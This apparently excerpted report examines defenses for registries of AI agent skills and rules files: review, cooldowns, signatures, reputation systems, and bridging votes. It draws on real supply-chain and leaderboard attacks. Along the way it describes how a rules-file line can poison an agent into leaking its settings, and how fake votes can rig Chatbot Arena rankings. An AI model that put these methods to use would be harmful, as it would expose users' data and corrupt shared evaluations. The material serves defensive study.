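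A second scanner could shorten the list of skills that people need to review. Suppose two scanners each catch 95% of attacks and wrongly flag 5% of harmless skills, and their mistakes are unrelated. If people reviewed only the skills that both flagged, they would see 142 of the 157 malicious skills and about 246 harmless ones, so 37% of the skills they reviewed would be malicious. Real scanners share some mistakes, however. When Chen and colleagues inspected the real skills that *SkillsMetric* had scored as riskiest, most were legitimate security tools, which a scanner based on a language model could also flag.

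The second scanner also discards some real attacks. Huang and colleagues warn that if a more cautious reviewer has the final say, the combined system can catch no more than that reviewer would.

A scanner checks the text without relying on the publisher's reputation, so it can also catch a harmful update from a hijacked account. This only works if the registry scans updates from trusted publishers too.

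## Does review or delay before release keep harmful edits out?

Review before publication keeps most bad edits by newcomers away from readers, and a week's delay would have protected users from most of the recent attacks on software packages. Both work less well against a patient insider, who may be exempt from review and may hide a change well enough that no one finds it before the delay ends.

Sites and projects review or delay edits in three ways. Some require approval before publication, usually only for people the site doesn't yet trust. Others require a second person to approve every change, including changes by trusted members. Others use a cooldown, where users wait before adopting a new version but nobody has to approve it.

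### Holding back strangers' edits

Flagged Revisions, an add-on to Wikipedia's software, shows readers the latest approved version of an article instead of the newest one. Edits by trusted users go live immediately, while other edits wait in a queue until a trusted volunteer approves, corrects or undoes them.

Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, studied 17 Wikipedia editions that turned on prepublication moderation. They compared the 12 months before with the 12 months after, allowing for each edition's own trend. Because the editions differ greatly in size, the researchers expressed each change in standard deviations, a measure of how much an edition's monthly numbers normally vary.

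The number of bad edits visible to readers, meaning published edits that someone later undid, fell by 1.27 standard deviations overall. It fell by 1.78 among editors without accounts and by 1.76 among people making their first edit from a new account. Among returning editors, many of whom the system trusts, the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

These are large drops, but they partly follow from the design, since the system hides every untrusted edit until someone approves it. The study also counted any edit that nobody undid as good, even if it was a plausible lie that a reviewer had approved.

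Critics had feared that the wait would drive people away. Edits by people without accounts did fall, by 0.63 standard deviations. Tran and colleagues treat this drop as failing their stricter test for chance results, but their published p-value of 0.003 is below that test's cutoff of 0.00625, so the drop is probably real. They found no clear fall among new account holders or in total edits. Before the change, about 67% of new account holders whose first edits never appeared came back for another session within 60 days, and the system lowered that rate by only about 2%. The study could reliably detect only changes of 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed smaller losses.

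The share of edits that people later undid hardly changed. The system hid bad edits but did not discourage people from making them.

Trusted editors are exempt from review because they make most of Wikipedia's edits, and checking them all would swamp the reviewers. German Wikipedia automatically trusts an account after 300 edits, at least 30 of them with comments. Someone making ten harmless edits a day could qualify in a month. The system therefore stops lone vandals and new fake accounts, but it doesn't stop an insider or someone who hijacks a trusted account, because their edits go live without review.

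German Wikipedia could run the system because it had 19,994 users with the right to review, and the median edit by someone without an account waited two hours. Russian Wikipedia had about an eighth as many reviewers (2,422), and its median wait was more than 13 days, over 150 times as long. When edits arrive faster than volunteers can check them, the backlog keeps growing, so a modest shortage of reviewers can cause a very long wait.

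The Wikimedia Foundation stopped accepting requests for new deployments of Flagged Revisions in April 2017. By then 24 language editions had adopted it, but the code was poorly maintained and configuring it for each community took staff time. Reviewers complained about the interface, and the software did not tell editors whether a reviewer had accepted their work. None of these problems is a reason to doubt that approval before publication works, and a simpler tool could avoid several of them.

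Developers who copy Wikipedia for training data may not benefit from the review. The software stores edits awaiting review in the page's history, so a harmful edit timed for a dataset copy fails only if the developer copies the approved version instead of the newest one.

### What reviewers miss

In August 2020, two researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed patches to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, to see whether its reviewers would accept them. Wu and Lu (2020) explained in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* that they used a program to find places where the code was one condition short of a security hole. They then wrote fixes for small, real bugs, each fix under five lines long. These fixes also supplied the missing condition. If a maintainer approved a patch, the researchers planned to reveal the flaw immediately and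 offer a correct version.

The Linux Foundation Technical Advisory Board's *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021) traces what happened to the four patches that university researchers sent under two false names for a study. Maintainers accepted one, but it was valid because the researchers had misunderstood the code and their intended flaw did no harm. Maintainers did not accept the other three, which had real flaws. They recognized one of these as a copy of an earlier bad patch. A reviewer spotted the error in another within five hours and suggested a correction.

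Wu and Lu's account implies that maintainers had approved the flawed patches before the researchers stepped in, but the board says maintainers found the patches wrong themselves. An LWN article quoted in destinyland's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* adds that the planted bugs were not always the reason for rejection, so a reviewer can reject a bad patch for being clumsy without noticing that it is dangerous.

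Three rejections are too few to show how often review works. A reviewer who missed half of all such flaws would still catch three in a row one time in eight.

The aftermath of the experiment gave better evidence of how often faulty changes pass review. In April 2021, a new batch of poor patches from the university led kernel developers to suspect, wrongly, that the experiment was still going on. The senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman asked the community to stop accepting the university's patches, and volunteers rechecked 435 earlier changes. They found 39 that needed to be removed or fixed, including the valid patch sent under a false name, and another 25 that other developers had already corrected. So more than 60 faulty changes, about one in seven, had passed review. According to LWN, almost all the university's patches addressed real problems, so the faults were probably honest mistakes.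 Someone trying to hide a flaw should get it past review at least as often.

The researchers withdrew the paper on April 26, 2021, after a conference had accepted it. The University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) explains that they had not asked for permission because maintainers would then have watched for the patches. They could have asked one senior maintainer, who could have kept the secret and blocked any flawed patch that got through.

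The Minnesota method has a close equivalent in prompts. A new line in a rules file might tell an agent to include its settings in every error report, which is harmless unless an older line tells the agent to post error reports publicly. A reviewer who reads only the changed lines will miss the combination, so it is safer to read the whole file, which is usually short enough for this to be practical.

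If every change needed a second approver, one stolen account or one insider would not be enough to get a harmful edit released. *Not In My Git Yard*, by Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), credits manual review, along with luck, with stopping the known attempts to plant back doors in widely used projects. But the second approver has to be independent and read the change. A second approval adds little if two maintainers approve each other's work out of habit, or if the attacker also controls the second account.

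### Stolen credentials and a worm

Reviewing source code doesn't help if an attacker can publish without touching it. On npm, someone with a maintainer's publishing credentials can upload a new version directly. The attacker then usually waits for automated tools to pull that version into thousands of projects before anyone notices (Nesbitt, 2026, *package managers need to cool down*).

In August 2025, attackers published harmful versions of Nx, a popular set of build tools. The code ran when developers installed or built their software, collected their passwords and access keys, and sent them out. The harmful versions were available for about four hours.

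*Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (Dreizler, 2026) describes Shai-Hulud, the first self-spreading worm on npm, which appeared in September. On each infected machine, the worm collected credentials for npm, GitHub, and Amazon's and Google's cloud services. It used them to publish infected versions of the victim's packages, which infected the machines of people who installed them. It also made private code repositories public. The worm compromised more than 200 packages over three days, and a second wave in November reached roughly 800 in about a day.

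Such a worm hijacks the trusted account of every victim who has publishing rights. A filter that favors established publishers would have let the infected versions through, because they came from real publishers with genuine track records.

| Attack | Date | Approximate time available |
|---|---|---|
| Nx | August 2025 | 4 hours |
| chalk and debug | September 2025 | 2 hours |
| Shai-Hulud | September 2025 | 1 day |
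| Shai-Hulud, second wave | November 2025 | 3 days |
| LiteLLM | March 2026 | 40 minutes |
| axios | March 2026 | 3 hours |
| TanStack | May 2026 | 30 minutes |

These times are rough and come from Dreizler, who works for Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools. The one-day figure for the first Shai-Hulud wave seems inconsistent with the wave's spread over three days.

A short attack can still reach many people. ReversingLabs cites Datadog, a monitoring company, for figures showing that axios, a package for making web requests, has over 100 million downloads a week and that 174,000 other packages rely on it. That averages about 600,000 downloads an hour, though many would have been of older, safe versions. Schneider recounts in *Dependency cooldowns* that an attacker hijacked an axios maintainer's account and added a hidden dependency that installed malware. Within 39 minutes, the attacker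 had poisoned both release lines that axios maintained.

In the same month, attackers published releases of LiteLLM, a Python library that many AI applications use to call language models, that stole credentials. They may have got in through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. In the Trivy compromise, the attackers pointed existing version labels to harmful code instead of publishing a new version.

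### How much would a week's wait have helped?

In November 2025, William Woodruff argued that everyone should use cooldowns, which means waiting before installing a new version of a dependency. He observed that attackers may spend weeks or months getting into a project, but once they publish a harmful version, someone usually finds it within hours or days. A user who waits longer than that never installs it. Willison (2025) reports in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* that Woodruff did not expect cooldowns to stop every attacker.

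Woodruff tested cooldowns against ten past attacks. In eight, the harmful version was available for less than a week, so a seven-day cooldown would have outlasted it. A 14-day cooldown would have outlasted all but the attack on xz Utils, whose back door was public for about five weeks.

The count is slightly too high because one of the short attacks was on tj-actions, a tool for automated builds. The attacker moved an existing label to new code, as with Trivy, so a cooldown based on the age of the version number would not have delayed the new code. That leaves seven of the ten. Dreizler's list of ten attacks overlaps with Woodruff's but includes those from 2026. Eight of the attacks on it lasted less than a week, and one of those was tj-actions, which again leaves seven.

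Both lists also contain only discovered attacks. Back doors that are still hidden would count against cooldowns, but they are missing from the lists.

In *on dependency cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025) replies that the attackers expected people to update quickly, so they had no reason to be patient. If most users waited a week, attackers could write code that did nothing for the first ten days. This is a fair objection to treating "eight out of ten" as a forecast. But a scanner or a curious person can still read dormant code, and each extra day gives the owner of a hijacked account more time to notice the release and take the account back. That second benefit doesn't apply to an insider like Jia Tan, whose account isn't hijacked.

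The evidence that delay protects users of skills is mixed. Koi exposed the ClawHavoc campaign about five days after its first uploads, so people who installed only skills at least a week old would have avoided those early uploads. But people downloaded omnicogg for almost three weeks, so a seven-day wait would have failed to protect many of them. A wait is no use against money-radar, because its product list could change without a new version.

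### Urgent fixes and free riders

Delaying a release also delays repairs. If a new version fixes a security flaw that criminals are already exploiting, a week's delay leaves users exposed for another week. People make exceptions for such fixes, and Insanitybit adds that an attacker could take advantage of this by announcing a security flaw in the old version so that users rush to install the poisoned one.

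Most tools handle this by letting users exempt particular packages. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) describes a default one-week delay that developers can override themselves when they need a fix sooner. The company also exempts its own internal packages. An exemption is reasonable if a person first checks that the flaw is real and that the new version fixes it. Automatically exempting anything labeled a security fix would create the opening that insanitybit describes.

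Delaying a release does less harm for prompts and rules files than for most software. A skill for formatting slides, for example, is about as useful if it arrives a week late. The exception is a release that removes a poisoned line, because a delay would keep the bad version in use. The registry should withdraw the bad version and release its replacement without delay.

Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that cooldowns rely on other people getting hurt. Those who don't wait become unpaid testers, and everyone else is warned once enough of them are hacked. If everyone waited, there would be no early victims to warn the rest.

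Woodruff answers that a new version is public during the cooldown, so security companies can scan it before anyone installs it. That works for attacks a scanner can recognize, but it would not have worked for xz, because Andres Freund found the back door by investigating a slow login on a machine running it. The exposure times in Dreizler's list do not show whether scanners or victims noticed each attack first, so we can't tell from them how much detection would suffer.

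The worry is probably greater for skills than for packages. Scanners are worst at detecting harmful prose, and if nobody runs a skill, nobody can report odd behavior. Someone, perhaps the registry, would have to test new versions with fake passwords and no access to real files.

Paterson prefers to put the delay in the registry, which would hold each upload in a queue before releasing it. This would protect every user without any change to their settings, and nobody would be a free rider. The registry could also concentrate its checks on the queued uploads. But somebody at the registry would have to approve urgent fixes for early release, and attackers would target that person with plausible stories.

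### What signatures, pins and provenance prove

A digital signature is a code that a publisher computes from a file with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. A pin is a user's instruction to install one exact version of a file. It should preferably identify that version by its hash, so that installation fails if the file has changed. A provenance record is a signed statement of where a file came from, such as the source code version and build system that produced it.

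Signatures, hash pins and provenance records all help verify identity. A signature would let an agent tell a publisher's skill from the many others with the same name. Pinning by hash would have protected users of Trivy and tj-actions, because the attackers could move a label to different code but could not make that code produce the same hash. Provenance records make a stolen publishing key less useful. If users accept only releases from the project's own build system, they will reject a thief's upload from another computer. Insanitybit recommends provenance records and a public log of every release ahead of cooldowns.

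None of these measures shows that a file is harmless. Jia Tan's signatures on xz were genuine. A provenance record for the Amazon Q release would have correctly named Amazon's repository and build system, even though the attacker had put the harmful text there. Shai-Hulud stole GitHub credentials as well as npm ones, and a thief with enough access may be able to start a real build and get a genuine provenance record for it.

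Pinning also keeps a poisoned version in place if the user pinned one, and it stops repairs from reaching users who pinned a good version. It covers only the file itself, not any text that a pinned skill tells the agent to download.

These records are most useful after an attack, when investigators need to know which account published a file, from where, and who has a copy. Investigators can trace little when skills were copied without these details.

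### What AI registries and tools offer

ClawHub offers parts of this. Its numbered versions do not change, so users can pin one, and it now holds new releases until they pass its checks. This hold resembles Paterson's queue, but it ends when the checks finish, so it does not guarantee a minimum wait.

Rules files can have stronger protection because most of them sit in code repositories. GitHub lets a project require one or more approving reviews before anyone merges a change, and name the people who must approve changes to particular files. A project can apply these requirements to AGENTS.md or the .cursor/rules folder even if its requirements for other files are looser. They protect little if administrators or automated accounts can bypass them.

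Cooldowns are now common in the tools that install software packages, including the libraries that AI applications depend on. Willison (2026) dates the setting to October 2025 in Bun, December 2025 in Deno and February 2026 in npm. By the end of January, the Python tools uv and pip both let users exclude packages newer than a fixed date, and both now also accept a rolling period such as seven days. GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's packages, has a cooldown setting too, according to Woodruff (quoted by insanitybit). Most of these tools don't apply a cooldown unless someone turns it on.

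Semgrep also added a line to the CLAUDE.md file that its coding agents read throughout the company, telling them to set a one-week cooldown in every new project. The company reports that this has helped keep the setting consistent. But anyone who can edit the file can remove the protection from future projects by deleting that line, so changes to the file should require a second person's approval.

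## Can identity checks and reputation limit fake accounts?

Identity checks can make fake accounts expensive, and reputation rules can limit what an attacker can do with each one. Both fail if the attacker can afford enough convincing accounts.

### Why cheap accounts defeat a vote

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) gave the problem its name. Douceur considered computers that know one another only through messages, with no central authority to certify who is who. One computer can test whether two others are really distinct by giving them tasks that a single machine could not finish in time, such as two hard puzzles at once. He proved four limits on this approach:

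- An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as ten members.
- If the tests happen at different times, one machine can pass them one after another and collect any number of identities.
- If members accept anyone whom *q* existing members vouch for, *q* attackers can vouch for any number of fakes. A smaller group can do the same if it has the resources to pass as *q* members.
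- If honest members also test newcomers at different times, even the weakest attacker can get about one identity for every *q* honest members. With 1,000 honest members and *q* = 10, that is 100 identities.

The proofs assume that no trusted authority exists, so they don't rule out effective defenses by a skill registry, which is one. They do show that a registry's protection depends on whoever certifies its accounts. Douceur warns that systems often rely on such an authority implicitly, so an unrelated change elsewhere can remove their protection. If a registry accepts any GitHub account, its protection depends on how hard it is to open one.

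### Means, medians and majorities

Suppose 100 honest users each give a skill a score of 0.2 out of 1, and an attacker adds 20 fake scores of 1.0. The mean rises to (100 × 0.2 + 20 × 1.0) / 120, or 0.33. The median, which is the middle score when all the scores are in order, stays at 0.2. With 101 fake scores, the median rises to 1.0 and the mean to 0.60, so the median is the worse choice once the fakes are in the majority.

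The median also looks better in this example than it would in practice, because honest raters seldom agree exactly. If the 100 honest scores were spread evenly from 0.01 to 1.00, the 20 fake scores would raise the median from 0.505 to 0.605.

Robust averages like the median work only when most of the accounts that rated a particular item are honest. Even on a site with a million honest users, if only five have rated a skill, six fake accounts can set its median.

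### Reputation from a trust network

A site can give more weight to accounts with a good reputation. In many designs, members endorse one another, and the site calculates each member's reputation from the whole network of endorsements. Google's PageRank ranks web pages this way, treating links as endorsements.

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that fake accounts can exploit any such rule if it is symmetric, meaning that scores depend only on the pattern of endorsements and not on which accounts are involved. An attacker can copy the honest network with fake accounts that endorse one another in the same pattern. A symmetric rule must give the copy of the most trusted member the same score as the original. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of this result, in which no symmetric rule is safe even if the attacker can add only one account.

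Rules that score accounts from a chosen starting account can resist fakes better. The max-flow rule treats endorsements as pipes of different widths and scores each account by how much trust could flow to it from the starting account. Trust can reach an attacker's fakes only through the pipes that lead to the attacker, and adding more fakes doesn't widen those pipes. According to Loiseau, fake accounts can't raise the attacker's score under this rule, but they can improve the attacker's rank by lowering other people's scores. PathRank, which scores accounts by their shortest path of endorsements from the starting account, prevents fakes from improving either the attacker's score or rank.

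These results assume that the attacker can only divide up endorsements already received. Someone who persuades more honest people to endorse a fake account gains real influence. The site also has to choose where to start measuring trust. If it starts from its own staff, they decide whose opinion counts, and newcomers whom nobody has endorsed have no influence. If it starts from each user's own contacts, two users will see different scores for the same skill, which may be an advantage where people want different things. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol whose guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can share a site.

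### Influence that raters have to earn

Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008) summarizes a different method, the "influence limiter," which they had published the year before. It gives a new rater almost no influence and increases that influence as the rater proves useful.

Suppose a site predicts how much a user, Tara, will like various items. Each time someone rates an item, the software records how far that rating moved the prediction for Tara. If Tara later rates the item herself, the software can tell whether the earlier rating made the prediction better or worse, and it credits or debits the rater. It then limits the rater's influence on the next item so that:

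largest possible harm ≤ net help so far + c/n

n is the number of fake accounts the site is designed to withstand, and c is the maximum total damage they can do with their starting allowances. To limit 1,000 fake accounts to one unit of total damage, the site gives each new account an allowance of 0.001. An attacker can do more damage only after making contributions that do at least as much good.

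The method also discards useful opinions from honest newcomers. The loss per rater grows in proportion to log(n/c), so with c at 1, preparing for a million fake accounts instead of a thousand about doubles it. Resnick and Sami prove that every method with the same guarantee must lose information at about this rate, so none could withstand unlimited fake accounts without ignoring every rater. The loss is unavoidable because it takes many ratings to distinguish an informed newcomer from someone guessing at random.

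The guarantee counts only a rating's immediate effect on a prediction, not any misleading effect on later ones. It also depends on Tara eventually rating the item. A company training a model could use trusted staff in her place, but the false votes in *LLM Hypnosis* concerned obscure subjects that staff might never check. Because the limit applies to net damage, an insider could also rate items usefully for years, then use all the resulting credit to do damage on one item.

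### Rules that reward honesty

A site could also pay raters for honest answers, or at least give them no reason to lie. Paying raters for agreeing with others does not work. In Loiseau's example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers of a good one have a good experience 85% of the time, and buyers of a bad one 45% of the time. A buyer who has a bad experience should still expect a 54% chance that the next buyer has a good one, so if the site pays for agreement, that buyer can expect to earn more by falsely reporting a good experience.

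The peer-prediction method fixes this by treating each report as a forecast of another rater's report. A report of "good" becomes a forecast that the other rater has a 71% chance of saying "good", while a report of "bad" puts that chance at 54%. The site scores the forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the other rater's actual report. If the other rater is honest, the unhappy buyer can expect a higher score for telling the truth (−0.69) than for lying (−0.76).

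If one person controls both accounts, though, both accounts can always say "good" and score −0.34 each time. Honest raters average about −0.63, so in this example the scheme would reward fake accounts more than real ones.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that standard methods of training AI on people's comparisons are not strategyproof, meaning that a person can sometimes get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. It also proves that a fully strategyproof method must sometimes do *k* times worse than the best possible result, where *k* is the number of people giving feedback. The paper's own method estimates what each person wants and takes a cautious median of the estimates, so that people gain little by lying, under certain assumptions about the data.

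Taking the median of votes deters a real person from exaggerating, because making an outlying opinion more extreme doesn't change the median, but it does not deter someone who votes under 101 names. A company would have to find out how many people were voting before it could rely on this protection.

### Aiming votes at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public leaderboard for language models. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the names only after the vote, so an attacker who wants to promote one model has to recognize that model from its answer.

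*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that it is easy to identify which model wrote an answer. Asking "Who are you?" usually revealed the model's family, but the site discarded votes when an answer contained a model's name. The researchers instead collected 50 answers from each of 22 models to the same prompts and trained a simple classifier on how often each word appeared. With well-chosen prompts, it recognized most target models more than 95% of the time. Mathematics, programming and non-English prompts worked best.

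They then replayed the site's past votes offline and added an attacker who voted only after recognizing the target.

| Simulated change | Votes cast | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Second place to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Third place to fourth | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| Fifth place to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th place to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The paper says that moving a model one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes. Most of its results fit that figure, but pushing the third-placed model down to fourth took more than three times as many. The number of prompts is a better measure of the attacker's work, because the site picks models at random and the attacker has to keep submitting prompts until the target appears.

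Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to improve a model's ranking by also using votes in matches that don't include it. The site has over 190 models, so each appears in only about 1% of matches. But the site calculates all the scores together, with the same formula that reward models use to turn the difference between two scores into a probability of winning.

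A vote for C in a match between B and C lowers B's score, so an attacker's model ranked just behind B can pass it without taking part. In simulations with 20,000 rigged votes, this strategy raised the attacker's model by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only on that model's matches. The model still rose five or six places when it never appeared in a match.

Min and colleagues say their method needs only "hundreds" of votes. That was enough for some gains, but their most striking result, a rise of 15 places, took about 27,000. The models they promoted, such as Vicuna-7B, also ranked far from the top.

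### What made the attack more expensive

Without defenses, the main cost was about $440 to build the classifier. The first study gives a formula for the total:

cost = (number of accounts × price per account) + (number of actions × price per action) + cost of the classifier

A limit on actions per account raises the first term. If the site allowed 50 prompts per account, the 45,000 prompts needed to move from second place to first would take 900 accounts, costing $450 at 50 cents each or $18,000 at $20 each. Requiring a login tied to a phone number or social media account raises the price per account. Refusing repeated prompts raises the price per action, because the attacker needs a new classifier for each prompt, at about $2.20 each, or $99,000 for 45,000 prompts. Refusing repeats would do little against a model's own developer, who could hide a recognizable mark in the model's answers.

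A filter that flagged users whose votes would be very unlikely from an ordinary visitor was less reliable. In the researchers' tests, it caught attackers who voted at random when the target was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking. Publishing a slightly wrong ranking would expose the attackers who followed it, but would also mislead everyone else. Min and colleagues found that an attacker who cast about 20% normal votes could cut the filter's detection rate to 20% while losing less than 15% of the gain in rank. When they discarded votes for unexpected winners, their strategies still gained six or seven places.

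Both teams warned the site in 2024, months before publishing, and neither cast rigged votes on the real leaderboard. The site already had bot protection, rate limits and some detection of malicious users, and it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA tests. Its operators told the first team they knew of no real attempts at manipulation. So the results show what an attacker could do against weak defenses, and the cost of beating all of the site's defenses together is unknown.

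Arena's policy as of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard. Arena also publishes its ranking code and some of its data so that outsiders can audit the results. The policy does not mention bot checks or logins, though Arena may still use them. A new model is probably the easiest target, because it has few honest votes and the site may show it more often than others. The published data can also help attackers, since Min and colleagues' strongest strategy relied on past votes.

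False votes could matter beyond the ranking. Arena shares conversation data with developers who test unreleased models there, to help them improve the models.

### Judging raters by their record

Companies that train on feedback can look for bad raters in the data. Ju, Xu and colleagues tested this at Meta in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). They trained a small classifier to recognize unsafe messages, using 200 examples from simulated users who contributed about ten each. Half the users were honest, and the rest were "trolls" who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

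The team looked for suspect examples by training the classifier on part of the data and comparing its predictions with the users' labels on the rest. It could then remove the examples where the two disagreed, remove every user with too many disagreements, or do both. Another method, Soft Bootstrap, kept all the data and blended each label with the classifier's prediction.

| Treatment | Error with ordinary trolls | Error with trolls who posted only hard unsafe text labeled safe |
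|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspect examples | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspect users | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 12% | 28% |
| Soft Bootstrap | 24% | 21% |
| Remove exactly the mislabeled examples | 8% | 5% |

Judging users and examples together worked best against ordinary trolls. A single odd label may be an honest mistake, but several from one person are more suspicious. Removing whole users was less effective on its own because it also discarded the trolls' correct labels.

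The last column shows a more worrying case, in which trolls posted unsafe messages that contained no obvious bad words and labeled them all safe. Five of the six methods that Ju and colleagues tried made the classifier worse than using no filter, and the sixth, Soft Bootstrap, made no difference. The researchers suspect this was partly because no such messages were correctly labeled. An attacker who rewards false claims on subjects that nobody else rates would create the same conditions.

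The experiment was small and used simulated trolls, though judging users by their record also helped in a test on 527 real messages to Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. The method depends on users keeping the same account. If a troll cast each of ten bad votes from a different account, there would be no pattern to find. So the method works only if creating a new account takes more money or effort than the vote is worth to the troll.

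### One account per person

The most direct remedy is proof of personhood, which is evidence that each account belongs to a different person. A phone number is weak evidence because one person can buy many. A government document is stronger evidence, and so is an iris scan, which the identity project World uses.

Identity checks reduce privacy because the issuer handles documents or body measurements, and people can't replace an iris after its scan leaks. Volunteers who edit under false names to avoid a hostile government may stop, and people without documents lose access. Even an ordinary login could change who votes on Chatbot Arena and how they vote, according to the first study of the leaderboard.

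Cryptography can make identity checks less intrusive. In 2024 Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials", with each person getting only one from an issuer. The holder can prove to a site that they have a credential without revealing which one, and appears under a different pseudonym on every site. Each site can then enforce one account per person without learning who the person is. Users still have to trust the issuer to check people properly and not to issue credentials to fictitious people.

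Personhood checks also can't establish whether a vote is sincere. People can sell or rent their credentials, and a well-funded attacker can hire real people to vote. The patient insider is a real person with one account, and so is the owner of a hijacked account. For most registries, requiring full proof of personhood to rate a skill would be excessive. It makes more sense for the few important decisions made by counting votes, such as electing moderators.

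### Vouching for contributors

Some open-source projects now ask a person to vouch for newcomers. In February 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool called Vouch. A project keeps a public list of people its maintainers have vouched for and can refuse contributions from anyone else. It can also block people by denouncing them. Hashimoto built Vouch because AI tools had made it easy to produce plausible-looking but poor contributions.

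Vouching needs no documents, and it suits projects where maintainers already talk to contributors. Within one project, it largely avoids Douceur's third limit, because being vouched for does not let a newcomer vouch for others. The risk grows when projects accept one another's lists, as Vouch allows. Anyone the most careless project vouches for can then get into all of them, and an attacker who controls one small project can vouch for any number of fake accounts. A project can reduce this risk by importing only denouncements, though a hostile project could use those to shut out honest people.

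A vouch should let a newcomer propose changes but not publish them, since Jia Tan, who later put a backdoor in xz, would have earned a vouch with early patches to the project.

### When agents run the accounts

Many of these defenses rely on the effort it takes to write a convincing account's posts, vary its style and build up its record. AI agents can now do much of this work. One person could have 100 agents fix typos, answer questions and rate skills sensibly for months, each under its own name.

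AI agents make reputation easier to earn. At German Wikipedia's threshold of 300 edits, 100 trusted accounts would take 30,000 edits. No vandal would make that many by hand, but a group of agents could, and the edits might all be useful. Filters that look for copied text or identical voting patterns will also catch fewer accounts if each agent writes and votes a little differently.

AI agents also make it easier to pressure individuals. Two suspected fake accounts helped persuade xz's tired maintainer to share control. An attacker with agents could send a maintainer dozens of different complaints, all polite and well-informed.

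AI agents are less help in obtaining things from outside the site, such as an identity document, a cash deposit or the trust of someone who has met the applicant. A registry could ask for one of these before giving an account power over other people's work. A deposit that the registry returns after a year of good conduct would also discourage people from abandoning a disgraced account and opening a new one, though it would be harder on contributors with little money.

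Banning agents would be hard to enforce and would exclude honest ones, which may well have useful things to report about skills they have run many times. A registry can instead let agents submit ratings, tie each agent to the person or company responsible for it, and count all of that owner's agents as one voter. This rule would limit the influence of owners who declare their agents, but the registry would still need an identity check to find those who don't.

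## Does requiring agreement across opposed groups stop organized voting?

Requiring opposed groups to agree, a rule known as bridging, makes it hard for one group to get a contribution accepted on its own. A thousand fake accounts that all vote alike gain almost no influence from their number. But the rule can let a handful of accounts block a good contribution.

The largest test of bridging is Community Notes, on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters with different points of view find it helpful. A site could choose rules or skills for AI systems in the same way, though the notes themselves don't instruct AI. X publishes the program's code and data, so outsiders can test how well it resists manipulation.

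### How the score works

Raters mark a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe how the software models each rating:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

- The overall mean is how favorable ratings are in general.
- The rater intercept is how generous this rater is compared with others.
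- The note intercept is how helpful people find the note once the other terms are accounted for. X uses it to decide whether to publish.
- The rater factor is the rater's position on the main line of disagreement, usually political. The software estimates it from the person's past ratings, and the two sides get opposite signs.
- The note factor is which side the note appeals to, and how strongly.

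The software searches for the values that best reproduce the real ratings, with a penalty on large values. The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors, so when a note's support could come from either its quality or its politics, the software attributes the support mostly to politics.

For a single note, this amounts to drawing a straight line through its ratings, with the rater factor on the horizontal axis. The slope is the note factor, and the height at zero is the note intercept. Suppose the overall mean and every rater's intercept are 0.17, the typical values in the study. Subtracting both leaves 0.66 for a "helpful" rating and −0.34 for a "not helpful" one. If the raters on one side all have a factor of 0.5 and those on the other −0.5, a note with many ratings would score roughly as follows:

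| Ratings | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides say "helpful" | 0 | 0.66 |
| One side says "helpful", the other "not helpful" | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Only one side rates the note, and says "helpful" | 0.73 | 0.29 |

X requires an intercept of at least 0.40, so only the first note passes. A thousand more supporters from the same side would leave the second note's intercept at about 0.16, because the line already fits their ratings.

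If a note's supporters are all close together on one side, a "not helpful" vote from someone further out on that side can also tilt the line and raise the intercept. Selvam and colleagues prove that this can happen and call it undesirable.

### The current threshold and safeguards

*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) describes the rule as of November 2026. A note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5. The penalty works like about nine extra ratings of zero, so with the typical values above, even a note that every rater liked would need about 14 ratings to pass. X then holds the note briefly before showing it, and its status can change until two weeks after it was written. Since November 2025, a second model has also been able to publish notes with fewer ratings.

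Only about 9% of notes reach the public, and those appear on average 26 hours after the post. That is too late for most readers, which gives X a reason not to make the rule stricter.

Raters need an account at least six months old and a verified phone number. Selvam and colleagues list several further safeguards:

- A note needs at least four "helpful" ratings from each side.
- The software recalculates each score without the most active 0.1% of raters. A note that falls short in this test has to gather more ratings.
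- It looks for accounts that keep rating the same notes together, and may discard their ratings.
- If many raters report a problem such as unreliable sources, the threshold rises to 0.50.
- In some cases a published note stays up until its intercept falls below 0.39.

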